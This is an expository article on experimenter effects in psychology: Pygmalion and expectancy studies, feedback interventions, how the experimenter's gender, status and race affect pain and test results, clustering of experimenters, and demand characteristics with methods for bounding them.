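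The effect of about 0.2 with uninformed testers is therefore the best candidate for a change in the children themselves, though that change could still be in effort. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike had argued that very young children's scores depend heavily on their willingness to attempt the questions. Raudenbush replied that the effect vanished in grades 3 to 6 but came back at grade 7, when pupils had moved to a new school where no teacher knew their reputation. That pattern fits his account of teachers' beliefs well, but it is weaker evidence against effort than he thought, since twelve-year-olds can also try harder for a teacher who believes in them.

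### Soldiers and managers

Dov Eden, an organisational psychologist at Tel Aviv University, ran the experiment in the Israeli army. His 1982 study followed 105 trainees through a 15-week combat course, according to HRM's *Your expectations of employees can determine their performance at work*. *You Get What You Expect* reports that the four instructors believed a third of the trainees had high potential, a third had normal potential and the rest had unknown potential, but the researchers had assigned these labels at random. The "high potential" trainees did significantly better on objective achievement tests, had more positive attitudes and thought more highly of their leaders.

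At least some of this gain was probably real, because an objective test leaves little room for generous marking and 15 weeks is long enough to learn more. Achievement tests also cover what the course teaches, so extra teaching can raise those scores much more easily than a general IQ score.

*Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (McNatt, 2000) is a meta-analysis of such experiments in management settings, covering 17 studies with 58 effects and 2,874 people. The average d was 1.13, ten times Raudenbush's figure for IQ. An effect that large would put the average person in the high-expectation group ahead of about 87% of the comparison group. The average was 0.81 in another meta-analysis from the same year, which covered 13 effects in work organisations.

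These averages combine quite different outcomes. McNatt's studies measured exam scores, physical output and performance appraisals. If the manager who expects more also writes the appraisal, the rating may rise even if the work doesn't change. The effects were stronger in the military, among men, and for people who were initially expected to do poorly. People who start low have more room to improve, and their leaders may have been holding them back.

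A field experiment tested that last possibility without falsely telling leaders that some people had high potential. Researchers persuaded 17 randomly chosen squad leaders that a low score on a fitness test was not a sign of ineptitude, and gave 17 others no such guidance. Low scorers in the first group's squads improved more than those in the second, and were still ahead at a second follow-up test. They may have become fitter or pushed themselves harder, but it is hard to tell which from a fitness test.

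The effect doesn't always appear when leaders believe what they are told about their trainees. Dvir, Eden and Banjo (1995), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Gender*, raised the expectations of women leading female officer cadets and found no change in any measure of performance. Natanovich and Eden (2008), in *Pygmalion Effects Among Outreach Supervisors and Tutors*, later studied the effect in a university tutoring programme and presented their results as extending it to both sexes.

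Eden also tried to produce the benefit without deception, by training managers to show high expectations, create a supportive climate and credit successes to lasting ability. In seven field experiments, reported in *Implanting pygmalion leadership style through workshop training*, Eden, Geller and colleagues obtained 61 effects with an average correlation of 0.13 (a d of about 0.26). The effect may have been small because managers soon returned to their old behavior, or because it is harder to act out high expectations than to hold them. In *Pygmalion Training Made Effective*, Eden and Roni Sulimani report better results with anti-aircraft gunnery instructors after adding methods for strengthening trainees' confidence in themselves and in their equipment.

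### Four channels

Rosenthal proposed that teachers pass on their expectations through four channels. Climate is the warmth of a teacher's words and manner. Feedback is how closely the teacher's responses match what the pupil has done. Input is the amount and difficulty of the material taught, and output is the pupil's opportunity to respond, including how long the teacher waits for an answer.

A teacher's behaviour can help explain how expectations affect pupils' results only if it varies with what the teacher expects of each pupil and is associated with better results. Harris and Rosenthal gathered about 180 studies and estimated a correlation for each of these two relationships.

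| Channel | Expectation and teacher's behaviour | Behaviour and pupil's outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Feedback | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Input | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Output | 0.19 | 0.20 |

If teachers' expectations affect their behaviour, which then affects pupils' results, multiplying a channel's two correlations gives a rough idea of how much effect it could transmit. The products are 0.09 for input, 0.07 for climate, 0.04 for output and 0.01 for feedback. These figures may be too high, because the correlations in the second column don't establish cause. For example, teachers may smile more at pupils who are already doing well.

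Input is the channel most likely to change capability, since a child who has been taught fractions can solve more problems with them than a child who hasn't. Practice in answering questions should also improve capability. Warmth is harder to classify, because it could make a pupil study more all year or just try harder for that teacher on the day of the test.

### Five ways to raise performance

Harris and Rosenthal wrote their review for the US National Research Council, which wanted to know whether several fashionable techniques could improve human performance. Enthusiasts usually run the first trials of a new technique, so their expectations are an obvious alternative explanation for its success. The reviewers distinguished expectations introduced by careless study design from those that are part of the technique, such as a teacher's promise that the lesson will be easy. Better blinding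 can remove the first kind. The second kind may legitimately explain why a technique works, but then the rest of the technique may be unnecessary.

Accelerated learning came out worst. Its teachers relaxed the class, told pupils to picture themselves knowing all the answers, and then read the material aloud in changing tones of voice while Beethoven played. Across fourteen results, the technique's average correlation with learning was 0.29. But only one study assigned people at random, the teachers always knew which method they were using, and many studies had only one teacher per method. Harris and Rosenthal noted that warmth, eye contact and encouragement alone had shown correlations with learning as large as the technique's. They estimated that no effect would remain after allowing for expectancy and poor design.

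Neurolinguistic programming holds that people favour sight, sound or touch in their thinking, and that a counsellor gains their trust by talking in the same terms. In the study with the strongest result, the interviewers knew the theory and whether they were matching each person's style. Studies that used standard videotapes, or that classified people before the interview, found no support for the theory. Expectancy could therefore explain much of the theory's limited success. The successful results were mostly ratings of a counsellor, so anyone's actual performance may not have changed.

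Across 60 studies of mental practice, in which people rehearse a movement in their heads, the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.23. It was 0.58 for cognitive tasks, 0.21 for motor skills and 0.10 for strength. The experimenters usually knew who had practised. In some studies, the people who practised also visited the laboratory regularly and got attention there, while the comparison group went home and came back later. Physical practice still worked better than mental practice, and Harris and Rosenthal thought participants' own confidence was a more serious rival explanation than the experimenter's expectations.

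The most striking experimenter effect in the review comes from biofeedback, in which people watch a reading from their own body and try to control it. Taub and School noticed that one rather impersonal experimenter had taught only 2 of 22 people to change their skin temperature, while a friendlier colleague using the same technique had taught 19 of 21. In a deliberate test, people whose experimenter used first names, chatted and made eye contact changed their skin temperature by an average of 4.2 degrees, compared with 1.3 for people treated impersonally. No other variable the researchers had studied made as much difference. People can't change their skin temperature much just by trying to please, so the friendly manner seems to have affected whether they learned the skill. The test is better evidence about manner than about expectation, though, because the researchers told the experimenters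 how to behave.

Harris and Rosenthal lowered the average correlation for biofeedback studies in general only from 0.13 to 0.10. That reduction looks too small, because they also report that double-blind studies often found no effect.

The parapsychology studies asked people in sensory isolation to guess which of several pictures somebody was "sending" them. In 28 studies, they were right 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This research was the most careful of the five about random assignment and blinding, so the reviewers saw little room for expectancy effects. After allowing for other flaws, they still estimated a success rate of about a third, which is better evidence of flaws they missed than of telepathy. Results also depended heavily on who ran the study (the intraclass correlation was 0.63 among the ten investigators or laboratories).

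Harris and Rosenthal presented their adjusted figures as illustrations and rated the quality of each field by judgement. The fields they rated lowest had the largest reported effects (the correlation between quality and effect size was −0.85), but with only five fields this is suggestive at most.

### Praise, criticism and comparison

A trainer with no particular expectation still reacts to what the trainee does. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but according to *Performance Management*, it made performance worse in 38% of cases.

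Some negative results would occur by chance even if feedback always helped. The 607 comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, for a total of 23,663. If the true effect were always 0.41, about one in ten comparisons of that size would come out negative. Kluger and DeNisi therefore concluded that sampling error could not explain the failures. Whether people were told they had succeeded or failed could not explain them either, because both kinds of feedback had similar effects on average.

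Where the feedback directs a person's attention seems to matter more. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), argue that people who start thinking about themselves have less attention left for the task. Praise and destructive criticism both direct attention to the self, and feedback containing either helped less than feedback without it. "You're brilliant" and "you're hopeless" may therefore both draw more attention away from the task than "your elbow is too high" does.

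Comparing learners with one another has the same problem. By 1913, Edward Thorndike, an early theorist of learning, had noticed that school grades can impede learning, which he blamed on grades being vague and ranking pupils against each other. Kluger and DeNisi connect this with later work that separates "how well am I doing relative to other people?" from "how can I improve?". Feedback tied to a goal the person had already set worked better, probably because it kept attention on the task.

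The effect of feedback also grew more positive as tasks became simpler or more familiar. Kluger and DeNisi note that beginners, who need feedback most, seem to benefit least from the usual kind. In one experiment they describe, an experimenter sat beside people who had to pick out the odd light from three and touch it. The experimenter's presence made their hands move faster but if anything slowed their decision about which light to touch, though not significantly. A single score for the task would not have shown these separate changes.

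Kluger and DeNisi's explanation covers motivation but not learning, so it suits a test or a single work session better than a year of teaching. Sidney Pressey had studied learning earlier, before computers, with a device he built that immediately showed students whether each multiple-choice answer was right. He found that it usually helped them learn but made them worse at learning Russian vocabulary.

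Strength tests show changes in effort clearly, because muscles don't grow in the few minutes between attempts. Harris and Rosenthal reviewed a study in which 30 students pushed against a machine that measured leg strength. Before each attempt, the experimenters told them either to get angry and "psych" themselves up, to imagine a record-breaking kick, to concentrate on their legs, to count backwards or to rest. Students pushed harder after psyching themselves up or imagining the kick than after the other instructions. In a second experiment with separate groups, those who psyched themselves up also pushed harder than those who rested, with a correlation of 0.40 between instruction and strength.

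The instruction changed only effort, so the rested students' lower scores were the misleading ones because they understated the students' capability. An examiner who urges some people on and stays silent with others will find differences in strength that don't exist.

### After the trainer leaves

The effects of teachers' expectations seem to fade over time, so a child whom one teacher underrates is unlikely to fall steadily further behind as a result. Jussim's *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?* identifies four studies that followed pupils for long enough to tell, including Rosenthal and Jacobson's, which tested the children again in May 1966. None found that the effects built up, and all found at least some evidence that they faded.

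The original gains may have reflected learning as well as effort, even though they faded. A pupil who learned more about fractions than her classmates in one year may lose her lead when the next teacher covers fractions with everyone. Researchers would need to check whether she forgot the material or the others caught up, because a difference in IQ gains can't show which happened.

The expectations that teachers form on their own, without researchers planting them, predict how pupils will do. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005) concludes that this may be more because the expectations are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. Jussim puts the self-fulfilling effect at a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2. That figure already includes the combined effects of several teachers on the same pupil in the same period, so adding up their separate effects would count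 them twice. Outside classrooms, the few studies of whether self-fulfilling effects accumulate have had conflicting results.

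## The experimenter's gender, race and status

An identity effect is an experimenter effect that comes from who the experimenter is, or who the participant thinks they are, regardless of the result the experimenter expects. An experimenter can't change her sex between sessions the way a biofeedback instructor could change her friendly manner. Blinding the experimenter to the hypothesis doesn't remove identity effects, because an experimenter who doesn't know what the study predicts and reads the script perfectly still has a sex, a race, an age and an apparent rank.

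An identity effect can take two forms. In a main effect, everybody responds differently to a woman than to a man. In an interaction, the difference depends on the participant's own identity. Suppose people rate the same painful stimulus out of 10:

| | Male experimenter | Female experimenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating by men | 5 | 4 |
| Average rating by women | 4 | 5 |

Both experimenters record an average of 4.5, so there is no main effect. But a laboratory that employs only the man will report that men feel more pain than women, and one that employs only the woman will report the opposite. As with Adler and Boyd and their two test-takers, the interaction distorts the gap between groups, which is often what researchers want to measure.

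### The case that gender matters

In 2018 Colin Chapman and two colleagues published a review in *Science Advances* arguing that researchers should routinely record the experimenter's gender. According to WGBH's *A Scientist's Gender Can Skew Research Results* (2018), the idea came from Chapman's own work, where he had begun to worry that the experimenters' hormones were affecting the results. One man and two women had run the experiments, but nobody had recorded who ran which.

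The review collects many studies whose results depended on whether the experimenter and the participant were the same gender. Chapman told WGBH that this could affect even IQ, which people think of as stable. He cited a study from the 1970s, which is weak support for a general claim about ability tests.

The review also covers physiology. In one of its examples, described by Smithsonian Magazine, both men and women had higher systolic blood pressure when the experimenter was of the opposite sex. Chapman and colleagues suggest that participants want to seem likable or attractive to someone of the opposite sex, and that the stress of this affects the body. If so, the effect should be an interaction between the participant's sex and the experimenter's, and should occur mainly in heterosexual participants.

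Later experiments don't fit this explanation well. In *Placebo Effects on Stress, but Not on Pain Reports*, Vambheim, Daniali and Flaten (2021) applied painful heat to 59 people and electric shocks to 93 others. They measured participants' blood pressure and asked how tense they felt. Participants of both sexes showed less stress with female experimenters than with male ones. This is a main effect of the experimenter's gender, and for men it is the opposite of the effect in the blood-pressure example.

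The evidence from rodents is much stronger. In 2014 a team led by researchers at McGill University reported that male experimenters suppress signs of pain in mice and rats. Science News' *You smell, and mice can tell* puts the reduction in mice at 35%, compared with mice that had a woman in the room or only a camera. The camera recorded how the animals behave when nobody is there, and the results with women matched it, so the men were distorting the measurement.

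The cause seems to be stress, which dulls pain. McGill University (2014) compares the mice's stress response to that caused by 15 minutes of restraint in a tube or three minutes of forced swimming. A T-shirt that a man had worn was enough to suppress the mice's pain behaviour, so the men's handling of the animals or their expectations can't explain the effect. Other male animals, including cats, dogs and unfamiliar mice, had the same effect, so it wasn't peculiar to the men in that laboratory.

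*Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats* (2022) also found a stress response to male experimenters. The response was stronger in female rats and did not wear off over time, and smell alone could not explain it. The researchers did not measure the rats' stress hormone before the test, so they could only compare groups afterwards.

These results are a good reason to record who handles the animals in a drug trial, but they are a poor guide to human participants. The human findings are usually explained by people, especially men, wanting to look tough in front of the opposite sex. That explanation doesn't fit the mice, which were reacting to the smell of a strange male, and both male and female mice responded to men.

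### Fifteen studies of pain

Daniali and Flaten (2019), in *A Qualitative Systematic Review of Effects of Provider Characteristics and Nonverbal Behavior*, found 15 studies on whether the experimenter's sex affects pain, including the one on mice.

| Type of effect | Studies that tested for it | Studies that found it | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect of experimenter's sex | 15 | 6 | Less pain with men in four (including the mice), less with women in two |
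| Interaction with participant's sex | 10 | 5 | Less pain with an experimenter of the opposite sex in all five |

If the experimenter's sex made no difference, about one of the 15 studies should have found a significant main effect by chance. Six did, which is too many to attribute to chance, but their results contradict one another. One would expect this pattern if individual experimenters differ and each study has only a few of them.

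The interactions at least agree in direction, although one of the five is doubtful. It comes from a study of menstrual pain in which all 132 participants were women. They tolerated pain for longer with male clinicians, but without male participants, nobody can tell whether this was because the clinicians were of the opposite sex or simply because they were men. Without that study, the count is four out of nine, which is still far more than chance would produce. In three of those four studies, men reported less pain, or had a higher pain threshold, when tested by a woman.

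The fourth, by Kállai and colleagues, found the effect in both sexes. Four men and four women tested 160 people, who kept a hand in painfully cold water for longer when the experimenter was of the opposite sex. Kállai and colleagues also found higher pain ratings with female experimenters, which Daniali and Flaten count among the main effects. But Enck and Klosterhalfen (2019), in *Does Sex/Gender Play a Role in Placebo and Nocebo Effects?*, report that participants also tolerated the cold for longer with female experimenters. The longer exposure may well have caused more pain, so the ratings don't necessarily mean that the women made participants more sensitive.

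Counting significant results also gives small and large studies equal weight. Of the nine studies that found no main effect, one had 20 participants and another had 34, so both could easily have missed a moderate effect. A third had 219, so its null result is harder to dismiss.

### Spoken ratings and other measures

In most of these experiments, people reported how much something hurt, so the experimenter may have changed the pain itself or only what people were willing to admit.

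*The Influence of Examiner Gender on Responses to Tonic Heat Pain Assessments* (McDougall, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) measured pain in four ways. Two examiners, a 22-year-old woman and a 19-year-old man, each tested the same 38 people, with at least a day between the two sessions. Both examiners wore lab coats and followed a script. Participants were told that the examiner had changed because of a scheduling conflict, and none guessed the study's real purpose. The table shows how strongly each measure depended on the combination of the examiner's and the participant's gender. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that this combination accounts for, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

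| Measure | How the participant responded | Partial eta squared | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating after two minutes of heat | Told the examiner a number from 0 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Continuous rating during the heat | Moved a slider | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Pain threshold | Pressed a button when rising heat began to hurt | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Temperature control | Clicked a mouse to keep the sensation constant | 0.01 | 0.51 |

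In the spoken ratings, women reported significantly more pain than men with the female examiner, but not with the male one. Whether a laboratory found a sex difference in pain would therefore probably have depended on which of the two examiners ran its tests.

The effect gets smaller as the response becomes less conversational. The simplest explanation is that people felt much the same heat but described it differently depending on who was listening. In another study in Daniali and Flaten's review, men reported less pain to female experimenters, but their heart rate variability did not differ, which also suggests that the pain itself had not changed.

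The four measures may also differ in precision, and a noisy measure can hide an effect that a more precise one would reveal. McDougall and colleagues did not test whether the examiner's gender mattered more for spoken ratings than for the other measures, and one significant result alongside three non-significant ones doesn't establish that it did. The pattern is only suggestive, because the study had 38 participants and another sample might have produced a different ordering.

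Speech doesn't fully explain the effect either, since Kállai's participants kept their hands in the water without having to say anything. But they could choose when to give up, just as they could choose what number to report. People have less control over their heart rate. An experimenter's identity may therefore matter most for responses that participants can adjust at will. If so, it should affect a test of persistence more than a vocabulary test, because people can choose to spend another five minutes on a puzzle but can't choose to know what a word means. The pain studies can't confirm this, because none of them measured ability.

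### One man and one woman

Seven of the 15 pain studies used one male and one female experimenter. If participants report less pain to the woman, it may be because of her gender or because she is calmer, older or better at explaining the task. Even McDougall's examiners differed in age by three years. Testing more participants doesn't separate the effect of gender from these other differences, because the same two people test everyone.

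Enck and Klosterhalfen raise this objection to several placebo experiments, whose effects may be "not sex- but personality-linked". They also describe a trial of 120 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. The patients of the one female physician improved more than those of her two male colleagues, whether they received the drug or a placebo. The difference may have been due to her skill as a doctor rather than her sex.

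The intraclass correlation (the share of variation between experimenters) gives a way to work out the cost of having so few. Call it ρ, and suppose that each experimenter tests m people. If the total variance of the scores is 1, then:

variance of one experimenter's average = ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

The second term shrinks as m grows. The first doesn't, because it comes from the experimenter. If the participants were all independent, the variance would be 1/m. Dividing the real variance by 1/m gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the factor by which clustering inflates it. The number of independent participants that would give the same information is therefore:

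effective number = total participants / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With two experimenters, 40 participants each and a ρ of only 0.05, this is 80 / (1 + 39 × 0.05), or about 27. Two thirds of the participants have in effect added nothing. Spreading the same 80 people over more experimenters recovers most of the loss:

| Experimenters | Participants each | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 27 |
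| 8 | 10 | 55 |
| 20 | 4 | 70 |

Recruiting more participants for the original two experimenters would barely help. With 1,000 participants each, the effective number of participants would be 39, and it could never exceed 40.

Ignoring the clustering produces false positives. Suppose that men and women are equally good experimenters on average, but individuals vary enough to give a ρ of 0.05. A study using an ordinary significance test, with one male and one female experimenter who each test 40 participants, would find a "gender effect" about a quarter of the time instead of one time in 20.

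Even the effective number of 27 overstates the strength of the design. Testing whether women differ from men as experimenters requires comparing the difference between the sexes with the usual difference between two experimenters of the same sex. A study with one man and one woman can't do this because it has no second experimenter of either sex. The same problem applies to interactions between the experimenter's sex and the participant's. If men report less pain to the female experimenter, the study can't show whether they would do so with women in general or only with her.

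The studies with one man and one woman did not find more effects than the others, even though the argument above suggests they should have. Only one of the seven found a main effect, and two of the five that tested for an interaction found one. Among studies that used several experimenters of each sex and tested both men and women, two out of three found the interaction. These numbers are very small, but they give no sign that the interaction comes from the quirks of individual experimenters.

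Results can still change when the experimenters do. Enck and Klosterhalfen describe three placebo experiments from a laboratory in Tromsø, Norway. In the first, with five female nurses as experimenters, a placebo relieved pain more in men than in women. In the second, with three male and three female experimenters, the female experimenters got a larger placebo response from men than from women, and the male experimenters got no placebo response from either sex. This looked like an effect of the experimenter's sex, but in the third experiment, with four experimenters of each sex, men responded more to the placebo with a male experimenter. In both the second and third experiments, men reported less pain to female experimenters.

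In a master's thesis, *An Investigation of Stereotype Threat as an Insight into the Replication Crisis*, Booth (2025) examines the claim that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. In experiments on women's mathematics, the experimenter's sex may be one such reminder. Booth found that many of these studies used a single experimenter or one of each sex, and few used several of each.

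Booth had four men and four women run a computer game in which female students clicked on targets. On an easy version, students who read a neutral statement improved on their practice score by 26% with female experimenters and 64% with male ones. On a hard version, they improved by 6% with female experimenters and got 12% worse with male ones. Intimidation by male experimenters alone doesn't explain these results, because it should have made the students do worse with men on both versions.

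To see what a study with only one male and one female experimenter would have found, Booth analysed two such pairs separately. For each pair, Booth compared students who had the man, the hard game and a statement about the stereotype with students who had the woman, the easy game and the neutral statement. The first group's odds of hitting a target were about an eighth of the second group's with one pair of experimenters and nearly double with the other, so either pair alone could have supported a confident conclusion.

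This result doesn't reliably measure how much experimenters differ. Booth had to exclude more than half of the 130 students, mainly because they had taken an earlier version of the study or the game had malfunctioned. The remaining 63 were spread over eight experimenters, so a pair of experimenters would have tested about 16 people across eight conditions, or two in each. Booth admits that the demonstration has weaknesses. The analysis also treats every click as independent evidence, although each student clicked many times. This is the same clustering problem as before, but with clicks grouped within students instead of students within experimenters, and it makes the results look far more certain than they are.

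How much this matters depends on the size of the correlation. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.05, 80 participants split between two experimenters would provide about as much information as 58 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate would be about 9%. In 2020, Katherine Thorson, Wendy Berry Mendes and Tessa West looked for experimenter effects in data from 1,341 participants and 160 experimenters. They found that experimenters accounted for little of the variance in participants' physiological responses, with little evidence that the experimenter's gender, race or status mattered.

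Because it comes from 160 experimenters, this is better evidence about physiology than the blood-pressure example in Chapman's review. It is weaker evidence about what people report, since an experimenter might change a participant's rating without affecting their heart. It also can't establish whether the experimenter affects scores on ability tests, where effort matters more.

### Status and race

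Status is easier to study than gender because a researcher can introduce the same person as a professor to some participants and as a student to others. Any difference in results then comes from the title, not the person's personality. Similarly, one sentence in a prompt can change who seems to be questioning a language model.

Daniali and Flaten found five studies of status and pain and two of status and placebo effects, and all seven reported an effect. Such agreement among small studies suggests that others may have gone unpublished. "Status" also means something different in nearly every study. In one, the high-status experimenter was the one who made no mistakes. In another, with 262 patients, the confident practitioners also spent 45 minutes being warm and attentive, while the others spent five minutes and said little. The patients may have been responding to the practitioners' confidence,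 kindness or time, which are not part of their identity.

Three of the studies do compare people by rank or professional appearance:

- Among 117 women, those with a professor as experimenter tolerated more pain and found it less unpleasant than those with a graduate assistant. Their blood pressure also reacted more strongly.
- Among 96 people, mostly women, a professor obtained higher pain thresholds than a student did. The difference was larger for men.
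- Kállai's 160 participants tolerated more pain when the experimenter seemed professional than when the experimenter seemed informal.

Together, these studies are fair evidence that people tolerate more pain for a high-status experimenter. The blood-pressure result may mean that a professor makes people more alert or more nervous. Either could raise or lower scores on an ability test, depending on how hard the questions are and how anxious the person already was, so the pain studies don't show that a high-status examiner gets higher scores.

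The examiner's race has attracted more attention in ability testing because it could affect comparisons between groups. If Black children scored lower with white examiners than with Black ones, and white children did not, a school system with mostly white examiners would exaggerate any gap in scores. Daniali and Flaten left out studies of race, but psychologists had debated its effect on IQ scores decades earlier. Jerome Sattler and James Gwynne reviewed the published research in 1982 and stated their conclusion in the title, *White Examiners Generally Do Not Impede the Intelligence Test Performance of Black Children*.

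A particular child may still do badly with a particular examiner, and an average over many examiners won't reveal it. Studies that use only one examiner of each race also share a weakness with the studies of gender. A difference between the two sets of scores may reflect the examiners' personalities rather than their race. If the scores don't differ, a difference in personality may have cancelled out a real effect of race.

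## What participants think a study wants, and the effect of being watched

Participants in an experiment usually try to work out what it is for. If they guess correctly, they may act in ways that produce the expected result, even when the experimenter doesn't know the hypothesis and reads every word from a script. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for cues to what a study is testing and what response the researcher wants. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the experimenter's manner. The procedure is often a cue too. Someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will expect the scores to differ, and a volunteer who does a task without an AI tool and then with one can guess which result the researchers hope for.

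### Two thousand sheets of sums

Martin Orne, of Harvard Medical School, was studying hypnosis and needed a task that people would refuse to do unless hypnotised. His group gave volunteers a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them that the experimenter would return eventually. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In a second version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still worked for several hours, and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

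These informal trials had three or four people in each group, but they suggest how hard volunteers will try. The volunteers kept up their speed and made few errors on work that hardly anyone would do at home. A laboratory score may therefore be fairly close to a person's capability but a poor guide to what that person ordinarily does.

Orne thought that participants want to be "good subjects", who help science by behaving in ways that support the hypothesis. To see whether cues alone could alter test results, he and Karl Scheibe made a study look like research on sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with little to see or hear. Ten people signed a release form and sat for four hours in a room with a red panic button. The room was well lit and had comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so there was no real deprivation. Ten others were told they were the control group and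 sat in the same room without the button. Everyone took ten tests before and after. Of 14 measures, 13 differed between the groups in the predicted direction, and six of the differences were significant at the 10% level, where chance would produce one or two. But telling people they are in a control group is also a cue, and the controls may have tried to show no change.

Participants may also want to look good. In 1965 the psychologist Milton Rosenberg described "evaluation apprehension", anxiety about winning the experimenter's good opinion, or at least avoiding a bad one. This can conflict with wanting to help the researcher. If a researcher expects tired people to do badly at mental arithmetic, a tired volunteer would have to get sums wrong to support the hypothesis, even if they want to look clever. On most ability tests, looking good means scoring well, so evaluation apprehension should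 make people try their hardest, unless the anxiety gets in the way.

### Noticing, wanting and being able

Cues about what a study is testing, called demand characteristics, change a result only if participants notice what is being tested, want to help or resist, and can produce the response. Corneille and Lush argue in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* that these cues can produce genuine experiences as well as faked responses. In the rubber hand illusion, for example, people come to feel that a fake hand belongs to them, and some may really feel this because they gather that they are expected to.

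Participants who want to change their score on a test of ability can lower it much more easily than they can raise it, because they can perform as far below their capability as they like but can't exceed it. Extra effort can still often raise a score, since most people aren't at their limit to begin with.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured how much researchers' requests raised or lowered participants' effort. Online participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. The researchers told some that they would "do us a favor" by working harder than normal, told others the same about working less hard, and made no request of the rest. Some participants received only a flat fee, while others also earned one cent per 100 points.

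| Request | Average points, flat fee only | Average points, with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work harder | 1,620 | 1,968 |
| None | 1,364 | 1,904 |
| Work less hard | 1,020 | 1,796 |

Without the bonus, the request to ease off lowered the average score by 344 points, and the request to work harder raised it by 256. With the bonus, the drop was 108 points and the rise was 64, and neither was significant. The bonus was worth only about 19 cents to a typical participant, but it raised scores more than the request to work harder did. So people on the flat fee performed well below their capability, even when they were trying to please. Pressing keys depends more on effort than a vocabulary test does, so a request would probably shift vocabulary scores less.

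### How much do participants help?

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues shifted responses slightly towards the hypothesis, with an effect size of g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The measure g is d with a correction for small samples.

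That interval describes only the average. Effects varied between studies (a standard deviation of 0.28) and within them (0.18), for a combined standard deviation of about 0.33. A new study could therefore plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero, meaning participants moved away from the hypothesis. A researcher who tried to correct a result by subtracting the average effect of 0.21 would often make it worse.

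Several large online experiments have found no shift. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, respondents chose between two news items, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their own party. Across the five experiments, respondents who knew the hypothesis were no more likely to confirm it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reported the same result with 2,254 participants, who played a game about sharing money, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise on attitudes to a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not how they responded.

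Some of these null results may be due to participants not noticing the cues. A third of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could pick the right hypothesis from a list without being told it. In the first survey, telling respondents the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If knowing it had shifted the newly informed respondents' answers by half a standard deviation, the overall average would have moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which even a survey of over a thousand people could easily miss.

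Mummolo and Peterson also offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. One experiment tested whether people are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the payment increased this effect by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in a more representative panel, whose members were also much less likely to have taken in the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that respondents are largely unable to confirm a hypothesis on purpose. But the Mechanical Turk workers evidently could in that experiment, so without the payment they probably didn't care to.

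These experiments also told participants the hypothesis in plain words, and Orne expected such explicit cues to work badly. He suspected that the most powerful cues are not obvious, and that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants "lean over backwards to be honest". The online results are good evidence that reading the hypothesis in the instructions won't ruin a survey, but much weaker evidence about the effect of an experimenter's tone of voice.

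Asking participants afterwards is not a reliable way to find out who was influenced. Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which the participant pretends to have guessed nothing and the experimenter is glad to believe it, because otherwise the data might be useless. Corneille and Lush cite a 2008 study in which researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted knowing it when interviewed at the end.

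### Bracketing the undistorted answer

Researchers can't remove every cue from a study, but they can give people a stronger one in each direction and see how much their behavior changes. Suppose people would naturally give away $4 out of $10, but give $5 because they sense that the researcher hopes for generosity. The researcher sees only the $5. She then asks one group to give more than they normally would, and they give $6. She asks another group to give less, and they give $3. The $4 that people would naturally give lies between those two amounts.

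This bounding method works only if people mostly comply with the requests and the requests are stronger than the original cue. If the request to give less had lowered the average only to $4.50, the range of $4.50 to $6 would not have included the true value. To test for compliance, de Quidt and colleagues had 999 people make the same choice twice, the second time with a request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. Nobody can directly test whether the requests are strong enough, because researchers never observe the undistorted choice.

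To bracket a difference between two conditions, the researcher combines the requests that would shrink it most, and then those that would enlarge it most. In the key-pressing experiment, the bonus raised the average by 540 points when there was no request. The limits on its true effect are:

lowest = 1,796 − 1,620 = 176

highest = 1,968 − 1,020 = 948

Even the lowest figure is above zero, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain the whole effect of the bonus. A milder sentence, which only told people what the researchers expected, gave a much narrower range of 530 to 588. Across eleven tasks, the average gap between people who got the upward and downward versions was 0.13 standard deviations for the milder sentence and 0.6 for the request for a favour.

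The method estimates what people would do if they weren't trying to please anyone, which may be well below their best. The range for people paid a flat fee is 1,020 to 1,620 points, but people offered a bonus worth about 19 cents averaged 1,904.

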